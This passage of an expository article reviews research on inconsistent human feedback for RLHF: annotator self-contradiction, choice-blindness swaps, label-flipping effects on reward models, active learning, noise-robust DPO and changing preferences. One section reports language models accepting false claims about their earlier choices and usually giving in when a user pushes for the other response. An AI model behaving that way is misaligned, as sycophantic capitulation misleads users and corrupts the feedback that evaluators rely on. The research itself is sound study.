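The researchers suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, changing the question when people construct their preferences, and training on genuine preferences.

The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that the researchers chose because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They acknowledge that this sample can't show how common each type is among all answers. They also classified each case partly by its subject matter. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. But a person who scored the reply to "Hello" by comparing it with other responses they had just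 read could have had a reason for giving it very different scores.

Repeated questions can't detect every problem of this kind. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator could repeat their own answers every time, yet the two would still disagree about what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find such cases.

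### How often the scores conflict

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is by comparing the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar items. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

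Both totals include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved identical responses, and people can give different scores to different responses without being inconsistent. An appendix reports a rate of 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs chosen with the same similarity threshold, so the result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

The PluriHarms total comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other, such as a request for a graphic account of animal cruelty over a milder version. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from these four pairs and differed in the expected direction.

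The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. People scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these gaps to wording, but the averages support that explanation for only one of the pairs. The second reactor prompt scored 15 points lower on average, which suggests its wording made it sound less dangerous. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average score, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Some people must have rated the second prompt higher and others lower, as they would if the changes were random.

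### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the labels?

The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of their ratings

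Nobody had to answer the same question twice. Variance within a theme can make a careful annotator look inconsistent. For example, someone who gives a harmless privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 has high variance within that theme.

The researchers then simulated small annotation projects. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and labeled the prompt harmful or harmless by majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since removing either half changes some verdicts, a comparison with randomly chosen halves would be needed to tell how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

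The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, since random errors would not favor either direction. The gap is real, but their abstract presents it as the effect of filtering, which is smaller. If the two halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half the gap, or 6.6 points. The scale's upper limit may also contribute to the gap, because ratings of obviously harmful prompts bunch near 100 and so vary less.

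None of this shows that the stricter annotators were right. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

### Objections to the argument

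Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time because they weigh two real considerations differently on different days, their answers still show a weak preference. But if they choose A because of its position on the screen, a model trained on their answers will learn the effect of position instead of a preference. Some researchers would say that existing methods can already handle these problems, for example by adding each annotator's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree only that such methods can help.

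A related objection, that errors average out in a large dataset, is a good argument about random scores for greetings but not about wording effects.

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for the conflicting scores than having no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they also found inconsistency among annotators who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the content and wording. This makes carelessness unlikely as the only cause, but people who pass such checks still make slips. One person scored the same accurate answer about whether burying a geocache is allowed at 89 once and 15 another time. It seems at least as likely that the person made a slip as that they had no preference.

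The researchers' cheapest proposal is to repeat 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary annotators. With 20 repeats, someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

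Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human feedback may become less important as developers turn to tasks whose answers a program can check, but expect it to remain central to safety training and personalisation. They also say that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect finished models.

### Swapping people's answers

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen for what they rejected and see whether the person notices. In the best-known example, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. Wu adapted the method to RLHF with 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, described it as their selection and asked them to explain why it was better.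 Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected.

Participants did not mention 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 mentioned none of their four swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the response they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

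The explanations show that many people hadn't lost track of their preference, however.

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said the response wasn't the one they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

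Participants clearly defended the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of the explanations. More of the explanations matched the original choice, so those participants may have remembered it and not read the new page closely. Language models initially sorted the explanations, and Wu suggests having people check a sample.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often people would change their answers, because nobody chose from the same pair twice. Wu lists such a test as future work. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation, so the results are more relevant to the common safeguard of asking annotators to explain their choices, because a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the choice reflected a firm preference.

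Replacing human annotators with language models may not help. Wu had 15 models choose between two responses and then told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had given no reasons for their first choice, four of the 15 accepted the claim significantly more often, and in one the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure had a much stronger effect. When the user said the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

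### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu reversed some of the choices in HH-RLHF to see how unreliable answers affect a reward model, then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. One model had 86 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and the other had 2 billion.

Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one, fell much faster. It halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss this drop.

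A smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault, though. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and someone then flips a random share s of all labels. The share of labels that favor A becomes

p′ = 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s

With 20% of labels flipped, p′ falls from 90% to 74%. In a Bradley-Terry model that fits the data perfectly, A's lead would fall from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The lead roughly halves because the labels are less reliable, but A still ranks first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Accuracy can stay high because it depends only on which response ranks first.

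Other results show the damage from the flips more clearly. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

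Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, the benefit of choosing among more responses shrank. At 50% it disappeared, which was inevitable because the labels then contain no information. The altered reward models still gave their own picks scores that rose with the number of responses, so a developer who relied on them would have seen scores improve steadily. The test measures agreement with another reward model, not with people.

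The damage depended on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the smallest-margin flips reversed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the largest-margin flips and 20% for random flips.

Wu's experiment is harsher than ordinary inconsistency, so the result may overstate the harm of inconsistent answers to close pairs. A person who can't decide between two responses chooses each about half the time, so their answers carry little information. Wu reversed every label in the group, which taught the model the opposite of what people had said. The result is better evidence about errors that many annotators share, such as a wording effect that consistently favors the worse of two similar responses.

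Developers typically use reward models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, according to Wu, and larger ones may tolerate more errors. Both models in the experiment were also trained on the same dataset, and Wu estimates that 10–15% of its labels were already noise before any were flipped. If annotators' random errors add up to 10–20%, as the repeat studies suggest, these experiments imply that accuracy would fall by a few points at most. Errors that annotators share could do more harm at the same rate.

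### Do active learners choose the least reliable pairs?

A company that pays for each comparison has good reason to use active learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that measure a pair's value by its Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an answer would pin down the model's weights. For a Bradley-Terry model with a linear final step, a pair contributes

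p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where p is the probability that the annotator chooses A, and z is the list of differences between the two responses' features. The first part is largest when the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. The second part is largest when the responses are very different.

If only one weight is unknown and the system can make the responses as different as it likes, the most informative pair under the formula is one where the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time. A near-tie that splits 60–40 provides less than a tenth as much information, because the responses must be very similar to produce that split.

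With several weights, a pair can be close even though the responses differ greatly, because their advantages cancel out. The earlier example of preference noise shows why this could be a problem. It set one dependent against one year of waiting, then three dependents against four years, with patient A ahead by 0.1 both times. By the formula, the second comparison contributes 12.5 times as much information in total, since 3² + 4² = 25 and 1² + 1² = 2. But when the weight on dependents varies, the second answer is also much less reliable. The formula overestimates how much information that answer provides because it assumes that errors depend only on how close the options are.

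Evidence from people supports this. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants were least consistent on pairs with several advantages on each side. Language model responses often involve similar trade-offs, such as when one is more cautious and the other more useful. An active learner that selects such pairs may therefore collect less reliable answers than a random sample would suggest.

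Active selection can still save a lot of labelling. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used Fisher information, applied to the final layer of neural reward models, to select comparisons. This method performed very well against other selection methods on several language models and datasets. They recommend choosing pairs with moderate differences in reward that also cover a wide range of responses. Comparing responses to different prompts made labelling even more efficient.

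Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, go further and look for pairs with a *large* predicted gap in quality, on the grounds that these provide a good signal for training the language model. In their experiments, actively chosen data matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. This approach should also suit human annotators, who rarely change their minds about clear differences, although the system learns little about how people settle difficult trade-offs.

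Most earlier theoretical guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels needed, which depends on how hard the particular problem is. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these are for deep networks. It also describes methods that choose which annotator to ask, and these could send difficult pairs to the people best able to judge them.

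Active learning can also conflict with the way developers clean their data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often remove or downweight items on which annotators disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped every "slightly better" answer. If an active learner selects close pairs because they are informative, and a later filter removes them because the answers are inconsistent, the company pays for answers it never uses. The reward model then learns mostly from easy comparisons, and a test set cleaned in the same way won't show how it handles hard ones.

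## How can a system learn from answers that change?

Discarding inconsistent answers is easy, but it removes hard comparisons along with mistakes. A system that keeps these answers needs a rule for interpreting them. It should average the answers if one was a slip, but drop the older answer if the respondent has changed their mind. Applying the wrong rule makes the estimate of their preferences less accurate, so a designer should start by measuring how often answers change.

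### Planting repeated questions

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published political surveys in which people chose between two options, such as candidates, immigrants or housing developments. Respondents answered five comparisons, then saw the first one again with the options on opposite sides. They chose the same option 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the survey. None of the 9,472 people in the full set of surveys reported noticing a repeat.

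To estimate a disagreement rate d to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a designer needs about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

independent repeats. For a rate of 15% and a margin of five percentage points, that comes to 196. By the formula for independent errors, the result would put the error rate between about 5% and 11%. One person can't supply 196 repeats in a session of 60 questions, but 196 people can supply one each. With 20 repeats from one person, the margin is about 16 points.

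The time between a question and its repeat determines what the repeat measures. Clayton and colleagues wanted only a few minutes between the two answers, so that nothing else in the respondent's life could explain a change. A designer who also wants to detect drift needs a second set of repeats in a later session. Swapping the sides of the two options exposes someone who always picks the one on the left, since their two answers will never agree. Without the swap, they would appear perfectly consistent. In three further surveys, Clayton and colleagues found that swapping made little difference to the agreement rate.

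The repeats can also correct the results. Random errors pull every average towards 50%, so they make the effect of a feature look smaller than it is. If p is the error rate, the corrected effect is

corrected effect = raw effect / (1 − 2p)

Agreement averages 77% across the eight surveys, which gives a p of about 13%. If having an elderly dependent raises a patient's chance of being chosen by 10 points in the raw answers, the corrected effect is 13.6 points. The correction can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose the raw effect is 20 points among older respondents, whose repeated answers agree 90% of the time, and 18 points among younger ones, whose repeated answers agree 70% of the time. The corrected effects are 22 and 28 points, so the younger group cares more about dependents.

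This correction relies on errors being independent and not favoring either option. Clayton and colleagues found that agreement hardly depended on which options people saw, except in extreme, artificial cases. That seems to conflict with the kidney and lottery studies, but those researchers deliberately chose easy and hard pairs, while the political surveys combined features at random. An active learner doesn't choose questions at random either, so its designer should repeat some of the questions the learner asks. If a few near-ties cause most of the disagreement, the correction will be too small.

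Some projects use repeats to decide whose answers to trust. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots that adapt to their users, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants who answer them consistently. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this kind of check with having an expert review the answers. In its analysis, self-consistency gives a better estimate of an annotator's quality over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when people are evenly divided. In that case, disagreement with the expert is weak evidence that the annotator was careless.

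However, an annotator who always chose the longer response would answer repeated questions consistently without judging the quality of the responses. Weighting annotators by their consistency across sessions would also penalise someone who had reconsidered and changed their mind.

### Models that expect errors

The Bradley-Terry model can give each respondent their own level of noise:

P(respondent i chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_i(u(A) − u(B))))

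A larger s_i means a more consistent person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports using a sliding scale like this, because its measure of inconsistency varied continuously across the people who rated harmful prompts, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove.

A few repeated questions give only a rough estimate of how often one person changes answers, so the system should combine that estimate with the group's average. Suppose someone changes five of 20 answers, or 25%, in a group that averages 15%. If the system gives the average the same weight as 20 more repeats, it adds three changed answers (15% of 20), and its estimate becomes (5 + 3)/40, or 20%.

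*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tolerates errors without using probabilities. The system draws several thousand sets of weights at random and counts how many of the respondent's answers each set contradicts. It keeps every set whose count is within two of the lowest, then asks about options that different remaining sets rank first. It stops when all the remaining sets rank the same option first.

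The counting rule would have helped in the failed search described earlier, where one mistaken answer ruled out the respondent's true exchange rate of 1.5. Under this rule, 1.5 contradicts one answer and the wrong value, 4.5, contradicts none, but both remain candidates, so the system keeps asking questions.

Escamocher and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents who chose among 1,000 options and gave a wrong answer 10% of the time. Each result is based on 100 respondents, and the ranges run from three criteria to six.

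| Method | Found the best option | Average number of questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting contradictions | 97–100% | 11–36 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian updating | 97–100% | 12–36 | 2.6–5.5 |
| Minimax regret | 28–60% | 5–17 | 3.4–4.1 |

Minimax regret used the fewest questions because it took every answer as correct. In a separate test with four criteria, the counting method was right every time at error rates up to 15%, 94% of the time at 20%, and 88% at 25%.

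The simulated errors were independent, and some of the proofs assume that a search that never stops would repeat every question infinitely often. Repeating a question would do harm if the respondent made the same error each time. If someone misreads one comparison the same way three times, their true weights contradict three answers, and the system would reject those weights in favor of a set that contradicts none.

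### Correcting the training loss

Language model developers usually have one answer per pair, so they can't count contradictions for each person. They can change the training loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. Let L(w, l) be the usual loss when response w beat response l, and let L(l, w) be the loss with the result reversed. If a random share ε of the labels is wrong, the robust loss is

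L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, the recorded result gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed result a weight of −0.125. The negative term cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. If a is the loss under the true label and b is the loss under the false one, a correct label produces [(1 − ε)a − εb] / (1 − 2ε) and a wrong label produces [(1 − ε)b − εa] / (1 − 2ε). Averaging these using their probabilities, 1 − ε and ε, cancels the b terms and leaves a.

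The correction works only on average. When a particular label is wrong, the robust loss pushes the model further in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO would. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the robust loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

They tested it by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 out of 1, the same as for training on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Label smoothing, an older method that adds ε L(l, w) instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83.

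A designer has to choose ε but can't estimate it directly from how often people contradict themselves on planted repeats, because the formula treats flipped labels as an addition to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. The imaginary respondent who gives the kidney to patient A 67% of the time would contradict themselves on 44% of repeats even with no flipped labels. Using that 44% to set ε would count the same randomness twice. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε on held-out data, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a later method, ROPO, that doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

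Protecting against errors that aren't there has a drawback. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with two robust versions on a public health task in which the model turned instructions about whom to prioritise into a scoring rule. Another language model judged the results.

| Labels | Ordinary DPO wins | DrDPO wins | DPO-PRO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
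| Low noise | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO, the method proposed there, was the best of the three with noisy labels and the worst with clean ones.

Errors that many people share are harder to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested its method, GAPO, on labels flipped at random and on labels flipped to favor shorter responses. GAPO did better than other robust methods in both cases. The experimenters knew the preference for shorter responses was false because they had added it, but in real data people may actually prefer shorter responses.

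Other methods reduce the influence of outliers or remove doubtful pairs. *PORT* (2026) describes Filtered DPO, which drops a pair when a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one by too small a margin. This discards close calls as well as wrong labels.

### When the preference itself may have changed

A model that accounts only for errors will treat a change of mind as a series of errors. Suppose the system asks the same question once in each of ten sessions, and the respondent chooses B six times and then A four times. If the system assumes a fixed preference and a 10% error rate, B's lead of two answers gives a 98.8% probability that the respondent prefers B, even though they chose A in all of the last four sessions.

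Suppose the system also allows a 5% chance that the preference reverses between one session and the next. After the first answer of A, it still gives B a probability of 65%, because a slip is more likely than a reversal. The probability of A rises to 84% after the second such answer and 99% after the fourth.

Such a model also restores the value of repeated questions. If a preference reverses with probability r per session, the chance that it stands reversed after n sessions is

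[1 − (1 − 2r)ⁿ] / 2

With r at 5%, this is 20% after five sessions rather than 25%, partly because some preferences reverse and then reverse back. The system can no longer predict the answer with certainty, so asking again is worth h(0.20), or 0.73 bits, even if the respondent never makes an error. The table shows how the value grows when both options were equally likely at the start.

| Sessions since the first answer | Chance the preference stands reversed | Value of a repeat, no errors (bits) | Value of a repeat, 10% errors (bits) |
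|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Never asked | – | 1 | 0.53 |

After ten sessions, the old answer barely helps predict the current one, and repeating the question is almost as informative as asking it the first time. A system that deletes answered questions from its pool should therefore put them back after a while.

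A common model for preferences with many weights is a random walk, in which each weight moves by a small random amount between sessions. Suppose the system's estimate of the weight on dependents has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the weight moves by a standard deviation of 0.02 per session. After five sessions without new answers, the standard deviation of the estimate grows to √(0.03² + 5 × 0.02²), or 0.054. The model suits gradual, lasting change. It handles moods badly, because a weight that shifts during a bad afternoon has no tendency to return to an average, and later changes start from the shifted value.

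### Forgetting old answers

Sliding windows and discounting are simpler. A sliding window uses only the most recent answers, while discounting keeps them all but gives older ones less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to DPO. They multiply the loss on each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the answer, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

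The best γ depends on how much preferences move. In their analysis it is

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where d is the number of weights and B is an upper limit on the total distance the weights travel. With eight weights, 100 time steps and a limit of 2, γ is 0.95. Drift also makes learning slower. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, not the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four.

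Son and colleagues first simulated preferences that moved from one set of weights to another over the middle third of 100 time steps. The sliding window and discounting both did much better than ordinary DPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but discounting needed fewer training steps, even when the window exactly covered the period after the change.

Tests on a language model, Llama 2, created drift by changing where the labels came from. In one dataset, the answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from typical American views to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting older answers predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In another dataset, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one the later labels. There, discounting led by up to about 20 percentage points when the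 switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help much.

No real person's preferences changed in these experiments. For one dataset, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real system wouldn't have.

Discounting did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences were stable, but that test had 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. With γ at 0.95, their discounted weights still added up to about 2,000. If a respondent gave 60 answers, one per step, the same discount would reduce their total weight to the equivalent of 19 answers.

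Discounting older answers is the wrong approach for someone who is merely inconsistent. Suppose a respondent's preference is fixed, but they answer a close question wrongly 40% of the time. If each answer loses 10% of its weight with every new one, the total weight never exceeds that of ten new answers. The correct option then typically leads by the weight of only two, which keeps the system's confidence in it at about 69% however many times it asks. Without discounting, that confidence would keep growing. The same discount is useful after a real change of mind, because five new answers would outweigh ten old ones, whereas without discounting it would take eleven.

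Simulations by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy show that adapting can take time to improve results. When 75% of simulated users changed their preferences over three rounds and then settled, every method's scores fell sharply during the change. By the tenth round, their PEARL method, which forgets selectively, scored 3.6 points higher than the simpler system.

### Testing for a change

A system can also keep all its answers until it detects a change, then start again. *Active learning for data streams* describes learners with a detector called ADWIN, which compares older and newer results and drops the older ones when the averages differ too much.

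Planted repeats can test whether a respondent's preferences have changed, but a small set will miss many changes. Suppose a respondent normally changes 18% of their answers, and the system raises an alarm when at least eight of 20 repeats differ. If the respondent's preferences were stable, they would trigger the alarm about 2% of the time. If a quarter of their preferences had reversed, 34% of their answers would differ on average, but they would still trigger the alarm only 36% of the time. Checking whether the changes all favor the same feature would make the test more sensitive, since errors have no common direction.

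Dueling bandit research studies systems that must keep serving people while they learn. The system repeatedly shows two options, observes which one wins, and incurs a penalty, called regret, for showing poor ones. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) measures regret against the best option at each moment rather than one fixed favorite. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) divides time into periods of stable preferences, separated by change points that the system doesn't know in advance.

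*ANACONDA* (2022) presents a method that works without being told how often preferences change. It is also designed to ignore changes that don't affect the best choice, such as two films someone dislikes swapping places in their ranking.

These methods suit a music service better than a survey. Escamocher and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms assume a long series of choices, with a reward after each one. A survey gets no reward until it makes a recommendation, which it has to do after a few questions.

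### Changing the questions

The remedies so far change how the system interprets answers. The system can also ask questions that are more likely to reveal a change or get a stable answer.

Random questions can reveal a change the learner would otherwise never detect. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes a strategy by Zliobaite and colleagues that multiplies the learner's uncertainty threshold by a random number. The learner still asks mostly about cases it is uncertain about, but sometimes checks one it treats as settled. In the earlier example of a hidden change, a random question had a five in seven chance of exposing it. If one question in five were random, the system would find the contradiction after about seven more questions on average. When nothing has changed, however, that fifth of the questions would be less informative.

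A "no preference" option suits near-ties, because people no longer have to choose arbitrarily. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (2025) accepts this answer but asks a new question without updating the weights. Skipping the update wastes information. If a respondent can't choose between a patient with two more dependents and one who has waited three years longer, then a dependent must be worth about 1.5 years of waiting to them, a more precise estimate than either choice would have given. However, some people may use the option to avoid a painful decision.

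Asking how strongly someone prefers an option helps identify the answers most likely to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked the same question again were more likely to repeat a "much better" answer than a "slightly better" one, although the sample was small. Strength ratings are still hard to interpret. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a public dataset to test whether strong ratings from some annotators predict another annotator's choice. The paper acknowledges that this test can't distinguish a large difference in value from a small one that people judge very reliably. Someone who says "much better" may also just use the scale more freely than others.

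Questions with fewer trade-offs may help when a respondent's weights vary from day to day. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that chooses pairs of movements that differ mainly in the features it still needs to learn about. For each question, its model gives every feature a separate number for how much it affects the person's answer. If the person pays attention to something else, the robot will credit the wrong feature. Simpler questions also leave out some of what matters in real decisions. Clayton and colleagues found that people repeated 87% to 97% of their answers to ordinary survey questions a week later, compared with 80% of their choices between whole candidates. However, they expect the simpler questions to be a less valid guide to real choices.

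Asking people why they changed their answers can reveal causes that their choices alone can't. Most of the students who varied their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiment said they had done so on purpose, which no noise model could have shown. But Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that people sometimes give convincing reasons for a choice they never made.

The most direct approach is to show respondents their two conflicting answers and ask why they differ. If one was a mistake, the system could correct it. If they have changed their mind, it could discount the older answers, and if they find the options about equal, it could record a tie. The system should not show people their first answer until it has collected the second, since a reminder would encourage them to copy it. It should also let them keep both answers, because someone who feels pressed to be consistent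 may choose one just to end the conversation.

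## When two answers conflict, which should the system follow?

On Monday a respondent gives a kidney to patient A, who has one more elderly dependent than patient B. On Friday the respondent sees the same pair again and chooses B, who has waited a year longer than A. Suppose neither answer was a slip. As in the earlier example of a change of mind, the respondent's weight on a year of waiting rose from 0.20 to 0.35 while their weight on a dependent stayed at 0.30, so A led by 0.10 on Monday and B led by 0.05 on Friday. Even a perfect statistical model of both days could leave open who should get a kidney that arrives on Saturday.

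### The latest answer or the earlier one

One reason to follow Friday's answer is that it reflects the values the respondent holds now. People also tend to refine their views as they learn, so if the respondent spent the week finding out how much patients suffer while they wait, they knew less when they answered on Monday. But the latest answer isn't always the most considered one. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) notes that changes in values can be short-lived as well as lasting. If Friday's view fades by Sunday, the kidney goes to B only because it arrived on Saturday.

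Sometimes people want an earlier judgement to bind them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Arguably, the assistant should refuse. But the kidney respondent never made a request like Alice's, and without one, an earlier answer has little authority just for being earlier. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician, lost all interest, and now wants to study physics. Under a rule that always followed earlier preferences, she would have to accept if friends invited her to join a band.

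According to the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, judging a change in someone's preferences by their future preferences neglects their present interest in shaping who they become, while judging it by their current preferences ignores how they would see their own interests afterwards.

### An average over time

Pettigrew's own solution is to give every set of values some weight. He came to the problem through a personal decision, whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. He treats a person as a kind of corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own current beliefs but an average of everyone's utilities:

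U(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + … + α_nU_n(x)

Here U_i is the utility function of the self at time i, and α_i is the weight given to that self. A self gets more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, if the two share memories, beliefs and other mental features, or if they have similar values.

If only Monday and Friday count, and Friday gets a share α of the weight, patient A's lead is

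0.10(1 − α) − 0.05α = 0.10 − 0.15α

If Monday's and Friday's values get equal weight, A scores 0.025 higher than B. B scores higher only if Friday's values get more than two thirds of the weight. But Pettigrew's average covers a whole life, so the result also depends on how long the respondent held Monday's values and how long Friday's will last.

The calculation assumes that the two days' utilities are on the same scale. Tripling all of Friday's weights wouldn't change any choice the respondent made without error that day, but it would increase B's lead to 0.15, and B would win the equal-weight average. A system that took its scale from the Bradley-Terry model would favor the day the respondent answered more consistently, even if they cared more on the other day. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put the utilities of a person's different selves on a common scale, but pairwise choices alone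 don't determine that scale.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that splitting a person into time slices ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Someone who changes their mind usually thinks their old view was mistaken, and would be surprised to learn that the system still counted it.

### What the respondent would choose after reflection

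A system could instead aim for the answer the respondent would give if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. It would then give more weight to Friday's answer if the respondent had learned something relevant since Monday, but to Monday's if they were exhausted when they answered on Friday.

Following the answer a respondent would give after reflection works only if reflection leads to a single answer. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) doubts that it always does. He describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they stay single. More information would help this person if their wish to marry depends on still wanting to be married afterwards. But many ideals don't have that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then and stopped caring about honesty. Similarly,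 a respondent who believes that society owes something to patients' families wants patient A to get the kidney whether or not they still believe this on Friday. Fully informed versions of the respondent on the two days could still disagree.

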